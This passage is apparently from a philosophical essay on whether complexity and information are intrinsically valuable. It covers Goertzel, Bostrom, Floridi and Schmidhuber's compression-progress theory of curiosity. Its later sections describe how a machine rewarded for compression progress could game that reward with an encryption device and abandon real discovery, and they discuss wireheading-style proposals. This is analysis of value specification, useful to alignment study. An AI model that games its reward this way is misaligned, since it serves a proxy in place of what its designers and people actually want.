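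Gould's argument weakens Kurzweil's case less than Albright's, because much of Kurzweil's story is about technology, and engineers do deliberately improve their designs. But the drive then comes from what engineers want, so it is no evidence that the universe has a goal. Even if biologists found a strong drive towards complexity in every lineage, that would not settle Moore's question of whether what evolution drives towards is good.

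*The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) offers a later variation, in which complexity produces goodness. It claims that ethics and empathy grow in leading networks of people "apparently as a direct function of their complexity". But the same essay describes humanity as often coercive and destructive, and the most complex societies of the twentieth century fought its worst wars. Even if the claim were true, it would make complexity instrumentally valuable, as a cause of kindness.

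### From Transcension to Cosmism

Goertzel (2010) turned his view into a general philosophy of life in a short book, *A Cosmist Manifesto*. He took the name Cosmism from earlier thinkers, among them the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, and recommended "pursuing joy, growth and freedom for oneself and all beings". He intended these as goals for the whole cosmos as well as for individuals, but didn't claim to have proved them. He thought people could adopt or reject Cosmism like any other value system, and that sufficiently advanced minds might find it as silly as every other human philosophy.

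The draft included ten convictions that Goertzel had adapted from a list by a fellow transhumanist, Giulio Prisco. One was that there will be plenty for all minds who want it, and that new systems of self-regulation will stop the creation of minds from exhausting the resources of the cosmos. Prisco explained that "will" in these statements expressed an intention rather than a certainty. Limiting the creation of minds is a sensible intention, but it restricts growth for the sake of those who already exist, and Goertzel had said in 2004 that he would choose growth in such a case.

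Goertzel's dedication also fits poorly with his indifference to preservation. He dedicated the book to Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist and friend who died in the year Goertzel finished it, and called the death of great minds like Turchin's one of the "absurd horrors" that Cosmism hopes to abolish. If existing patterns had no claim to continue, a death followed by the birth of a more complex mind would be an improvement. Goertzel could answer that Turchin had not chosen to die, and that choice is one of the three values. That seems true but incomplete. People who mourn a friend do not usually think that the whole loss is an unfulfilled preference, and Goertzel's word "horrors" sounds like a reaction to losing something irreplaceable.

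### Bostrom's uninhabited society

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued against the "Panglossian" belief that a long trend towards more complexity, knowledge and consciousness gives good grounds for expecting evolution to keep leading somewhere desirable. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that history shows such a trend.

One reason for doubt is that the record of life's success is biased. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, observers would exist only on the others, and they would all look back on a history of success. Bostrom's main argument, however, was that complexity could go on increasing while everything valuable disappeared.

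He imagined that people learn to upload their minds by running detailed copies of their brains on computers. Researchers then find out how to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect those to modules from other minds. An upload that occasionally needs arithmetic can hire a specialist module instead of maintaining its own. It can do the same for language, and eventually for decisions about its own life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. Some uploads may enjoy doing everything themselves, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

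At the end of this process there might be no complete minds left, only an immense economy of modules. It could produce enormous wealth and contain structures more intricate and far more intelligent than anything on Earth today, yet include nobody whose welfare mattered. Bostrom wrote that this would be, in a sense, "an uninhabited society". He did not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious. He compared the modules and their networks to companies and states, which are complex but which people value only for what they do for the human beings in them.

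Bostrom argued that nobody has strong grounds for ruling out this outcome, though he did not predict it. His reason was that minds of the human type may be efficient only under the limits of human neurology. A defender of complexity's value could say that the cases of the cave and the two diseases involve too little complexity to matter. Bostrom's outcome is complex enough to rule out that reply, and most people would still see it as a catastrophe. Sandberg later said that diversity is good even where nothing is conscious, so he would have to see some good in this outcome.

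Bostrom's other scenario is easier for Goertzel to handle. In it, conscious workers survive but spend all their time on dull, repetitive labour, because those who pause for love, art or jokes fall behind. Such a world has hardly any joy, so Goertzel can call it bad while still valuing growth.

The uninhabited society is a harder case because Goertzel explicitly valued growth in "the sentient and unsentient parts of the world". On the scale used above, it would score 0 for joy, 10 for growth and 0 for choice. Its average of 3.3 is the same as that of static bliss, the future he introduced growth to avoid. If growth has no maximum, an uninhabited society with a growth score above 21 would outscore coexistence, even with no joy or choice.

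He could multiply the scores instead of averaging them, so that a zero for any value makes the total zero. The uninhabited society and static bliss would then both score 0, replacement 90 and coexistence 324. Growth would also be less able to overwhelm the other values, since replacement would need a growth score above 36, rather than above 11, to outscore coexistence. But a contented village where nothing ever changes would also score zero, which is hard to believe. Multiplication also makes patterns without joy worth nothing, so growth is no longer good by itself.

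Another reply comes from Goertzel's panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness, so no society could be wholly without it. He wrote that from one point of view people, rocks and equations are all "sparks of raw awareness". But then the rubble left by a war would be aware too, and nobody thinks that rubble has a good life. Bostrom's question is whether anyone in the society has a welfare, and the kind of awareness that rocks have does not settle that.

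A more promising answer is that such a society could not exist. Goertzel thought it likely that any general intelligence in the real world would have emotions of some kind, and that reflective consciousness arises in certain complex systems capable of advanced thought. If so, an economy cleverer than any human might have experiences too, in its parts or as a whole. Wilson, by contrast, regarded subjective experience as the result of flaws in human self-knowledge, and thought that reasoners without those flaws would always be more efficient in the long run. He did not want people to give up experience for that reason, because once they had dealt with competition, he wrote, being less efficient would just mean that things took longer. Neither had evidence that could settle the matter. Even if Goertzel is right, the society is good because it is conscious and may be happy, and its complexity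 matters as the cause of that.

He might also appeal to choice, on the grounds that nobody would agree to disappear. But the uploads in Bostrom's story disappear without ever agreeing to it. Each one chooses to hire one more module because it saves effort, and each choice may be free and sensible when it is made. Bostrom's remedy was a coordinated worldwide policy to control the direction of evolution, which would stop some uploads from choosing what they want.

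## Information ethics: Floridi's claim that destroying information is evil, 1999–2013

Half a century before Goertzel wrote about minds as patterns, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener described people that way. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he pictured a universe running down towards disorder, with a few islands, including living things, where organization grows for a time. Because a body keeps replacing its matter and only its form lasts, Wiener concluded that people are "patterns that perpetuate themselves". He likened disorder to evil as Augustine understood it, a lack of something good rather than a hostile power.

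The philosopher Terrell Bynum later presented Wiener as the founder of information ethics, a history he tells in *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wiener regarded animals, computers and even communities as cybernetic entities. He thought the line between living and non-living things was a "pragmatic choice". Bynum built on this in his "flourishing ethics", which holds that the good of human beings is to flourish as information-processing animals.

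Neither man thought that patterns are good in themselves. A tumour is also a pattern that perpetuates itself for a while, but Wiener would hardly have considered it good. He wanted people to use their abilities fully, and patterns mattered to him because he thought they explained what people are.

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher then at Oxford, went much further. Bynum contrasted Wiener's materialism with Floridi's debt to Plato and Spinoza, and Floridi accepted the contrast in *Understanding Information Ethics* (2009). He thought Wiener's picture of reality was too restrictive, though not wrong.

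### Information objects and entropy

Floridi began with computer ethics, a field that had many cases about privacy and hacking but no theory of its own. In 1999 he proposed that being, understood as information, and its opposite, entropy, are more fundamental than life and pain. On this view, ethics should ask what is good for any entity and for the whole that entities make up.

Floridi's method depends on levels of abstraction, which are choices about which features to observe. One can observe a woman called Mary as a unique person, a human being, an animal or a physical body, and each successive level ignores more features and covers more things. At the informational level, everything is an information object, a bundle of properties and rules for how it behaves. Floridi took the idea from object-oriented programming, in which programmers package data with the operations that apply to it.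 A chess pawn, for example, is white, stands on a certain square, moves forwards and captures diagonally. If the wooden piece is lost, players can use a cork instead. The infosphere consists of all information objects and their processes and relations, so it includes everything that exists.

Entropy, in this theory, is "the destruction, pollution and depletion" of information objects. It is neither the physicist's disorder nor Shannon's unpredictability. Floridi stated four principles about it, and their wording varied over the years:

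1. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
2. Prevent entropy in the infosphere.
3. Remove entropy from the infosphere.
4. Promote the flourishing of information objects and of the infosphere as a whole.

On this view, no object is evil, and the only objects with no worth are contradictory ones, such as a round square, which can't exist. Only actions and processes that damage other things are evil. A nuclear weapon in a bunker has a little worth, like everything else that exists, but using it is evil. Floridi concluded that an infosphere in which nothing ever changed would contain no evil. The frozen universe that Sandberg found boring would therefore contain none, although it would still fall short under the fourth principle.

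### The argument from Mary's corpse

Floridi made his main argument in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2002). He started from Kant's view that only free, rational beings have worth in themselves, and weakened it step by step.

1. Suppose that Mary is born brain-dead. She still deserves some respect, and nobody may simply help themselves to her organs.
2. Kant can't explain this, because Mary has no rational freedom and never will. It doesn't help to say that she would have been free if things had gone normally. That shows only that she would have deserved respect.
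3. So her worth must rest on something more general, such as being a living organism.
4. Her corpse deserves some respect too. In the *Iliad*, Apollo condemns Achilles for abusing Hector's dead body. The giant Buddhas of Bamiyan, which the Taliban blew up in 2001, also deserved respect, and they had never been alive. So life is too narrow a basis.
5. There is no good reason to stop at any narrower class of things, so the minimal condition for having worth is the most general one, being an information object.
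6. Everything that exists therefore has some worth for its own sake. This worth is minimal, and other moral considerations can override it.

The first four steps show at most that some lifeless things matter, and the fifth has to extend this to all of them. The fifth step treats the informational level of abstraction as the top of a single hierarchy. But in *Information Ethics*, Floridi (2008) told his critic Bernd Stahl that levels of abstraction rarely form such a hierarchy and that the right one depends on one's purpose. He recommended the informational level for anyone who wants an ethics that includes everything, so someone who doubts that ethics should include everything has no reason to adopt it.

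### The last copy of a file

Suppose a disk in a cellar holds the only copy of a town's parking fines for 1994. Nobody will ever read it. The caretaker can wipe the disk or leave it alone, and he loses nothing either way.

Floridi discussed almost the same case. He imagined two Earths that are identical except that a unique database survives on only one of them. He judged the Earth with the database slightly better "just because it would be an ontologically richer place". So the caretaker has a weak reason to leave the disk alone, though wanting it for his holiday photographs is presumably enough to override that. Floridi also called it silly to think that destroying an old copy of a database is a crime in itself, although a second copy is as much an information object as the first.

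People who would save the unseen cave may also want to save the disk, but those who saw no point in saving the cave will see even less in saving parking fines. The disk also raises a new difficulty, because wiping it usually means overwriting it with zeros, and a string of zeros is an information object too. If the disk is now poorer, the fines must have been better than the zeros, but being an information object can't be what made them better. Floridi's definition of entropy obscures this problem because it includes "depletion", which he explained as a marked reduction in quantity, content, quality "and value". His first principle therefore partly amounts to telling people not to reduce value, which helps only those who already know what has value.

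### Other reasons to respect a corpse

Kenneth Himma, a philosopher at Seattle Pacific University, thought the argument failed at a much earlier step. In *There's something about Mary* (2004), he pointed out that people who value only persons can still respect a corpse. It may be the body of someone who once had moral standing, or who would have had it in the normal course of development. A religious believer may respect it because God made it.

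One can also reject the first step. Himma found that students who believe death ends a person's existence often give up, on reflection, the idea that people owe anything to the dead. They explain funerals by the family's feelings, or by the good effects of keeping promises about wills. Himma thought that people do owe a corpse respect, but he would sooner give up that belief than accept duties to rocks and heaps of garbage.

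Philip Brey, a Dutch philosopher of technology, accepted that some lifeless things deserve respect but denied that this shows they have intrinsic value. In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008), he argued that respect for a thing is often respect for people. People handle a stranger's wedding ring carefully for the stranger's sake, and ancient statues may deserve care for what they mean to a nation or to humanity. Even if a rock, a tree and a temple all had intrinsic value, each might have it for a different reason, so there would be no need to look for a shared property.

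Floridi replied that Brey had reversed his argument. He said he had claimed that things deserve respect because they have value, and had never inferred their value from the respect. That describes his conclusion fairly, but in 2002 he had supported it with the examples of the corpse, the Buddhas and a geologists' rule against painting numbers on rocks. Those examples can support it only if respect is evidence of value.

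Without such evidence, Floridi's case rests on the burden of proof. Since nobody has a good argument that anything lacks intrinsic value, he said, people should treat everything as valuable until "proven guilty". Brey had cited the principle that people need good reasons to start valuing something for its own sake. Floridi thought this principle suited hatred better than love, and noted that most people once saw no intrinsic value in slaves or foreigners. When another critic, Edward Spence, said he could find no reason to accept the theory, Floridi put his reasoning in logical form, as a claim that is true because its denial is false.

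That inference is valid in ordinary logic, but Floridi hasn't established its premise. He has argued only that nobody has shown the premise to be false. Similarly, nobody has shown that the number of stars in the galaxy is odd, but it doesn't follow that it is even. Respect also takes resources once it brings duties to prevent and repair damage. A museum that has to look after every old bus ticket will have less money for its paintings.

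Floridi adapted a second argument from the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who held that every living thing has a good of its own because things can benefit or harm it. Floridi replaced benefit and harm with enhancement and damage, which can happen to anything, and added the condition that the thing's existence is good. He said all existing things meet both conditions. Himma objected that this assumes what it should prove. A scratch damages a car, but most people would say the scratch is bad for the owner and not for the car.

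### Whether anyone can destroy an information object

Himma also thought that the four principles were impossible to break. He took an information object to be a set of propositions that describes a thing. Sets and propositions are abstract, like the number two, so nobody can destroy them. If someone dumps Mary's body in a river, every truth about what she was like remains true. On this reading, things that never existed would also have worth, such as the son a childless woman might have had, because there is a set of propositions describing him.

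Floridi rejected this reading in his answer to Stahl. Information objects, he said, are the things themselves, considered as structures, and not descriptions of them. People can then destroy a corpse or a disk, and the son who was never born isn't an information object because he doesn't exist. This deals with the objection, but Floridi's 2002 article gave grounds for it by saying that the real pawn is "not a material thing but a mental entity". If so, burning the wooden piece destroys nothing that matters to the game. Suppose engineers had scanned the Bamiyan Buddhas in perfect detail before the explosion. The scan would preserve the structure of the statues, and Floridi would have to explain why that isn't enough.

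His clarification also makes the concept of information less important to the theory, because if information objects are simply things, the central claim is that existence is good. Floridi agreed that this is an old idea and described himself as updating the equation of Goodness with Being in Plato, Augustine and Spinoza. Himma had already remarked that if everything must have worth, material existence seems a more plausible basis for it than correspondence to a set of propositions.

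### Valuers, spam and viruses

In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* (2008), the philosopher Rafael Capurro argued that things acquire value through the ways people use, exchange and esteem them, rather than having it as a property of their own. Following Kant, he held that people, who do the valuing, have dignity, which has no price.

Floridi answered that valuing may recognize worth that is already there. He asked whether Capurro would have no value if nobody valued him. The example is persuasive because a person would still care what happened to him. The parking fines don't care about anything, so the same question about them is much less persuasive. Capurro insisted in a rejoinder that a value without an evaluator makes no sense. Moore and Sidgwick had disagreed about this a century earlier, and the exchange did not settle it.

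Capurro also complained that the principles would forbid deleting spam and computer viruses. Floridi protested that this confused his entropy with Shannon's. Since 1999 he had used the word to mean "Non-Being", the annihilation or degradation of what exists. He was right about the word, but deleting an email annihilates it in his sense too. He gave a better answer elsewhere. A virus damages other things, so destroying it can leave the infosphere better off, and he wrote that people must, unfortunately, destroy biological viruses for this reason. By the same reasoning, deleting spam would cause a little entropy and prevent more.

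### Flourishing, not bits

That answer requires people to compare amounts of entropy. John Barker, another critic, considered quantity of information as a measure of moral worth and found it a poor one. Floridi agreed and preferred to have no measure at all. He thought judgements about moral good and evil require practical wisdom, "not a pocket calculator".

Floridi values the existence and flourishing of information objects, regardless of how many bits they contain, so he has no reason to fill a library with random digits. A page of noise and a page of Homer are both information objects, and each has at least minimal worth. Some readers thought he was counting bits, with some reason, because in his 1999 version of the fourth principle he asked people to extend the quantity of information as well as improve its quality and variety.

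In *A Critical Analysis of Floridi's Theory of Semantic Information* (2010), the Dutch computer scientist Pieter Adriaans attacked Floridi's theory of meaningful information rather than his ethics. The theory requires information to be true. Adriaans argued that the mathematical theories of Shannon, Kolmogorov and others are one of the great achievements of modern science, and that Floridi only paid lip service to them. He thought they could account for meaning, knowledge and truth without a separate concept of semantic information.

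Much of this complaint also applies to Floridi's ethics, which uses the words "information" and "entropy" without the mathematics. His reply to Barker would apply here too, since he thought formulas were irrelevant to moral worth. *The Ethics of Information* (2013), his book bringing the theory together, again defines entropy as harm to entities, not as a loss of data. He was wise not to use measures that count bits, because coin tosses score highly on them.

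But without measurement, it is hard to explain why some changes count as destruction. When a hammer smashes a pane of glass, thousands of splinters replace one object. By a simple count of objects, the infosphere is now richer. Floridi would surely call this destruction, and most people would agree, because a window is more useful to them than splinters. Usefulness doesn't apply at the informational level, though, so the window must be better for some other reason.

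### Whether a value that everything has can guide a choice

Brey thought that the theory gave all information objects the same standing, so that a human being ranked no higher than a vat of toxic waste, and a work of Shakespeare no higher than a piece of pulp fiction. Himma argued that the theory can't explain why people usually bury a stillborn child but rarely bury a miscarried fetus, or why they respect any human corpse more than a rock, because all four are equally information objects.

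Floridi replied to Brey that things can all have some value without having the same amount, just as all physical things are extended in space without being the same size. He had never meant that a grain of sand deserves as much respect as a person.

This corrects a real misreading, but the comparison helps Floridi less than it seems to. Size is the amount of extension a thing has, so things can be ranked by their extension. They could be ranked as information objects only if some were information objects to a greater degree than others, and then Floridi would need the kind of measure he had rejected.

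In his reply to Barker, Floridi ranked things by how much good each one does for the infosphere as a whole. God, if there is one, comes at the top as the source of everything else, and a virus comes near the bottom. But contributing to the welfare of other things is a kind of instrumental value, so if this is what puts people above sand, the ranking doesn't come from the theory of intrinsic value. The ranking would also put a generous surgeon above a patient who can no longer help anyone. In 2002 Floridi had given moral agents the highest worth because they can look after the infosphere, which would similarly rank infants lower because they can't.

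He could instead say that people matter more because, at other levels of abstraction, they have feelings and reason. Himma had anticipated this reply. Anyone can appeal to feelings and reason, including people who think that information objects as such are worth nothing.

Some simple algebra shows what the minimal value can add, although Floridi would not have wanted to do the sum. Let each of $n$ objects have the same minimal worth $\varepsilon$, and let $w_i$ be whatever further worth object $i$ has. The total is

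$$V = n\varepsilon + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i .$$

If two choices leave the same number of objects, the first term is the same for both, so only the further worth can decide between them. The minimal worth matters when the numbers differ, but the result then depends heavily on how one counts. The list of parking fines might count as one object, or as one for each fine.

Adding up tiny values also creates a problem. A cubic metre of sand holds roughly ten billion grains. If each grain were worth $\varepsilon$ and a human life a billion times $\varepsilon$, a glassmaker who melted the sand would do more harm than a murderer. Floridi can avoid this result because he held that human dignity demands absolute respect, which no quantity of sand could outweigh. But minimal worth then has very little influence on decisions that involve people.

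Floridi denied that this makes it irrelevant. He said that other moral concerns don't always conflict with protecting information objects, and that when nothing else is at stake, as for the caretaker with time on his hands, their minimal worth still gives some guidance. He also compared his theory to environmental ethics, which starts from the general value of life and gives plenty of practical help. But valuing life gives people a reason to prefer a river with fish to a river without them, because some things are alive and others aren't. Valuing existence gives no similar reason, since everything exists. The nearest equivalent is a preference for more things over fewer, which brings back the problem of counting.

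Another objection is that the theory is too demanding, since nobody can live without destroying something. Floridi thought it a mistake to expect morality to be easy. Nobody objects to the requirements for an Olympic gold medal just because most people can't meet them. He suggested thinking of a good life as a score, in which people will inevitably do some evil and should try to do more good. This is a humane way to deal with unavoidable failure, but it requires some idea of how much each act counts.

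Brey proposed dropping the claim that everything has intrinsic value but keeping the respect for objects. People would protect databases, landscapes and works of art because of what these mean, or might come to mean, to someone. This would preserve most of the practical advice in information ethics, and the caretaker could wipe the disk without doing wrong. It would also turn the theory into one about people and perhaps animals, a change Floridi dismissed as a step back by several decades.

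*The value added of organized information* (2015) instead keeps the idea that information is valuable in itself, but distinguishes levels of organization. It treats matter, life, minds, civil society and cultural heritage as different kinds of informational system, each with its own evolutionary origin. Ranking these levels could place Mary above a rock and Homer above noise, which a ranking based on existence alone can't do. Vidal and Delahaye also claim that measuring organization by logical depth avoids Floridi's difficulties.

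## Compression progress as a goal for machines, and how it can be exploited, 2007–2012

Unlike Floridi, who refused to measure information, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist at the IDSIA research institute in Lugano, had a formula for a related quantity. It measures how much shorter an observer's description of its own experience becomes when the observer learns something, rather than how much information there is in the world. Schmidhuber had been building approximations of this formula into learning machines since 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argued that a drive to increase this saving explains curiosity, science, art, music and jokes.

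### How the reward works

Schmidhuber imagined an agent that stores everything it has ever sensed and done, and keeps looking for shorter programs that reproduce this history. Whenever it finds one, it gets a reward equal to the number of bits saved. If $h$ is the history so far and $C(p, h)$ is the length of the description of $h$ that a compressor $p$ gives, the reward is

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

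Suppose someone records the height of the tide a thousand times, at ten bits a reading. Without a rule for predicting the tides, she needs 10,000 bits. Then she finds a rule that takes 300 bits to write down and correctly predicts 900 of the readings, so she only has to store the rule and the 100 exceptions. Each exception takes ten bits for the reading and ten more to identify which reading it was. Her new description is 2,300 bits long, and her reward is the 7,700 bits she saved. If she learns nothing the next day, she gets no reward, even though her description is still 2,300 bits long.

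Both descriptions must cover the same history. If she took another thousand readings and her rule did equally well on them, her description would grow to about 4,500 bits. Comparing this with the earlier 2,300 would make it seem that she had forgotten something.

For Schmidhuber, data is beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter. He had already called interest the first derivative of beauty in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007). A song someone has just heard ten times doesn't interest her, and neither does one so strange that she can't find any order in it. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than people who haven't, and Schmidhuber thought this was because they can find the order in his music. When Schmidhuber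 learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

Rewarding compression progress gives no value to random data, such as a million coin tosses, even though such data scores highest on any measure that counts bits. An agent in front of a screen of white noise can never compress what it sees, while an agent in a dark room can do so almost completely and at once. Neither makes any progress, so both should be bored.

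The reward also differs from Goertzel's growth of patterns, because it depends on what somebody has yet to learn. An unseen cave yields none. A masterpiece yields none to a person who has fully absorbed it, so the theory gives that person no reason to keep it. And any fixed body of data can supply only a limited amount. If an agent improves its description of the same history $n$ times, the intermediate lengths cancel:

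$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[C(p_{i-1}, h) - C(p_i, h)\big] = C(p_0, h) - C(p_n, h).$$

The total can't exceed the length of the first description. An agent that wants more has to find new data, or make some.

### The 2009 Singularity Summit

Schmidhuber's paper treats compression progress as an instrumental value and doesn't claim that it is good in itself. He wrote that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he recommended building in curiosity because it helps when rewards for solving them are rare. He set aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

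Schmidhuber presented the theory in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. An attendee who wrote about it for Discover called it "probably my favorite presentation". The reporter who covered the conference live for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that much creativity adds rather than strips down, and asked where the compression was in a Jackson Pollock painting. There may be fractals behind it, but people admire the painting and not the equations. Schmidhuber could answer that people enjoy finding the order in the painting, and need the painting to do so. That may be true of some viewers, but it doesn't explain why they go back to a painting they have already seen many times.

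In *AI Alignment*, a 2016 Stanford lecture published by his institute (by then renamed MIRI), Yudkowsky recalled Schmidhuber saying in his talk that compression progress was the one goal anybody would need to give an AI. The live report of Schmidhuber's talk covers art, science and humour in some detail but contains no such proposal, so Yudkowsky may have been remembering an implication he drew himself. He stood up after the talk and said that a machine with that goal would build a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

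### A billion bits and a 128-bit key

The device first picks a random 128-bit key and hides it from the agent. It then encrypts a billion zeros with a good modern cipher and shows the agent the result. To anyone without the key, this looks exactly like a billion coin tosses. Trying every key would take $2^{128}$ attempts, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so the agent has to store all billion bits.

Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the whole record with "take a billion zeros and encrypt them with this key". If the cipher program takes 10,000 bits and the key takes 128, the new description has 10,128 bits, and the agent has saved nearly a billion. In the next round the device picks a new key. The agent already has the cipher program, so the new record needs only the 128-bit key and a short instruction to run the program again.

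| A billion bits of | Old description | New description | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Tiny | Tiny | About 0 |
| White noise | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Encrypted zeros, first round | 1,000,000,000 | About 10,128 | About 999,990,000 |
| Encrypted zeros, each later round | 1,000,000,000 | About 128 | About 999,999,870 |

An agent can't save more bits than it has taken in, and in the later rounds these devices let it save all but about one in eight million. Finding a law of physics is hard and wouldn't earn noticeably more reward from the same amount of data. A machine that cared only about this reward would have every reason to stop doing science and build as many of these devices as it could.

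Schmidhuber himself came close to describing Yudkowsky's device. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagined a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, like those Yudkowsky's device would produce, and every blue box holds noise. He used the example to show that an agent can learn where to find learnable patterns, since it needs only the policy of opening the next red box.

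Newer versions of the theory have the same difficulty. Herrmann and Schmidhuber, in *Position* (2026), treat interestingness as an estimate of future compression progress, and they argue that past progress can be a sign of more. An agent that has received a thousand keys on schedule would therefore have good reason to expect another key and the compression progress it brings.

### Looks and Rayhawk on what people find interesting

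In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), Moshe Looks, a computer scientist at Google, instead doubted that the theory describes people. His first caveat involves a program that turns a random seed of $n$ bits into $2n$ bits that look random. An observer who is then shown the seed can store it in place of the longer string, which saves about $n$ bits, and $n$ can be as large as one likes. Most people would find this very dull, however large the saving. Looks credited the caveat to Steve Rayhawk, who had proposed a simpler version.

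One possible defence is that someone who watches static on a screen remembers only that there was static, not the individual dots. That memory takes very few bits, so the seed saves her nothing, and she could still be driven by compression progress in what she does remember. But Schmidhuber's agent has to store everything, and he estimated that a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at roughly the data rate of a film. To use this defence, he would have to give up the requirement to store everything, at least for people, and explain how the brain decides what is worth storing before it has found the pattern.

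Looks's second caveat concerns hyperbolic discounting, the human habit of discounting a reward steeply for a short delay and much less steeply for any further delay. In a common formula, a reward $A$ after a delay of $D$ days is worth $A/(1+kD)$ now. With $k = 1$, ten pounds today is worth more than fifteen tomorrow (7.50), but fifteen pounds in eleven days (1.25) is worth more than ten pounds in ten days (0.91). People who know they have this habit may prefer rewards that they can't take too early. Looks thought that this preference often overrides the desire for compression progress. For example, a reader could get all the compression from a detective story on the first evening by turning to the last page, but many readers are glad when a serial makes that impossible.

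### What follows from the counterexample

Yudkowsky's device shows that compression progress would be a terrible sole goal for a powerful machine, but compression progress could still have intrinsic value. Similarly, a machine built only to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with tiny circuits in permanent bliss, and people horrified by this can still think that pleasure is good. Almost any single good would produce a bad outcome if a machine pursued nothing else, so the bad outcome can't show which goods have intrinsic value.

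Whether compression progress is good in itself needs a separate test. Suppose the device runs once, does no harm, and uses no resources that anyone wanted. Someone who thinks nothing good happened when the agent learned the key has a reason to deny that every saved bit is valuable, and that reason doesn't depend on machines running out of control. She might still value the compression that Newton achieved. A defender could say that the single round was slightly good, like solving a very easy crossword clue.

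Several repairs might make the goal safer.

Schmidhuber had already suggested counting running time as well as length. His formula adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so saving one bit is worth as much as halving the running time. This has little effect on the device, because decrypting a billion bits might take ten times as long as copying them, which would reduce a saving of nearly a billion bits by only three to four bits. Adding one bit for every step of computation would stop the device, but it would also make most scientific theories worthless, since working out their predictions usually takes more steps than copying the observations.

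A stricter rule would reward only the compression of data that the agent didn't produce. It would exclude most of mathematics, as well as painters, who make their own data, and physicists, who design experiments to get data that wouldn't otherwise exist. Schmidhuber wanted the theory to cover both painters and physicists.

Another possible rule would reward the agent only for regularities it discovers without help, so it would get nothing for a key that someone hands over. The device could then use weak keys with only thirty unknown bits. The agent would have to search through about a billion keys each time, which takes work but teaches it nothing. The rule would also give no reward for learning from a textbook.

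Schaul, Pape and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, distinguished compression progress due to the data from progress due to the learner's improvement. One could then hold the compressor fixed and measure only what new data adds. But if that compressor couldn't decrypt anything, a decryption key would earn no credit. Neither would an unfamiliar law of nature, the kind of discovery Schmidhuber most wanted to reward.

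The remaining repair is to combine curiosity with other goals. Schmidhuber's framework allows this, and he suggested adding the curiosity reward to the external one. This has the same problem that Goertzel had with growth: the device can produce curiosity reward without limit, so that reward will eventually outweigh everything else. A cap on the curiosity reward would prevent that. Once the machine reached the cap, however, all its further decisions would depend on its other goals, which somebody would have to specify.

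### The complexity of value

Yudkowsky thought it would take a very long time to say what those goals were. The complexity-of-value thesis holds that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short program captures what people want. Someone with extremely complex values might still want only peace and quiet, of a kind that takes great detail to specify.

Yudkowsky sets out the thesis on the wiki of LessWrong, a group blog he founded in 2009, and cites Schmidhuber's theory there as a cautionary lesson. He imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human being in a simulated world. Each proposal fails because of something people want that nobody had thought to mention. He adds that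 values are fragile, so a specification with 950 of its 1,000 bytes correct might secure none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it.

One of his reasons for expecting every simple formula to fail is that most strings of a thousand bytes cannot be described much more briefly. That is true of strings picked at random, but by the same argument astronomers should not have expected a short law to explain their tables of planetary positions, and Newton found one. Human values are products of evolution and culture, and nobody knows in advance whether they have a short description. Frankena's long list of ends is better evidence, since people have tried for centuries to reduce such lists to a single item and have not persuaded each other.

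Yudkowsky also allows that a fairly short program might pick out human values by simulating evolutionary histories until one produced a species like ours. The program would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard a vast number of thinking beings. If such a program exists, human values are more like the digits of pi than like noise, and the thesis applies only to descriptions that somebody could acceptably use. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) concluded that a machine should learn values from people in detail. The paper appeared in a volume that Schmidhuber and Looks helped to edit.

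### Complex values and simple futures

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote for LessWrong, argued in 2010 that a future that satisfied human values could be simple even if the values themselves are complex. He imagined an alien with every human value and one more, a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The alien wants this far more than anything else but has no means of doing it, so it lives much like a human being. If it ever passes its values to a superintelligent machine, the universe will become very simple, even though the alien's values are more complex than ours.

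Wei Dai thought that people might be more like the alien than they realize, because a galaxy's resources could easily satisfy many human desires. Suppose that friendship, art and discovery together are worth at most 1,000 points, which takes ten planets to reach, while each planet devoted to pleasure adds one point. A civilization with ten planets would spend them all on friendship, art and discovery. With a billion planets, it would still spend ten on those and turn the other 999,999,990 into orgasmium. Wei Dai said that this assumes the values add up, and that if they multiply, so that pleasure without friendship is worth nothing, friendship has to spread along with pleasure. He was unsure which description fits people.

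His warning matters to anyone who hopes for a universe rich in patterns and expects human values to lead to one. That will happen only if people keep wanting more variety no matter how much they already have.

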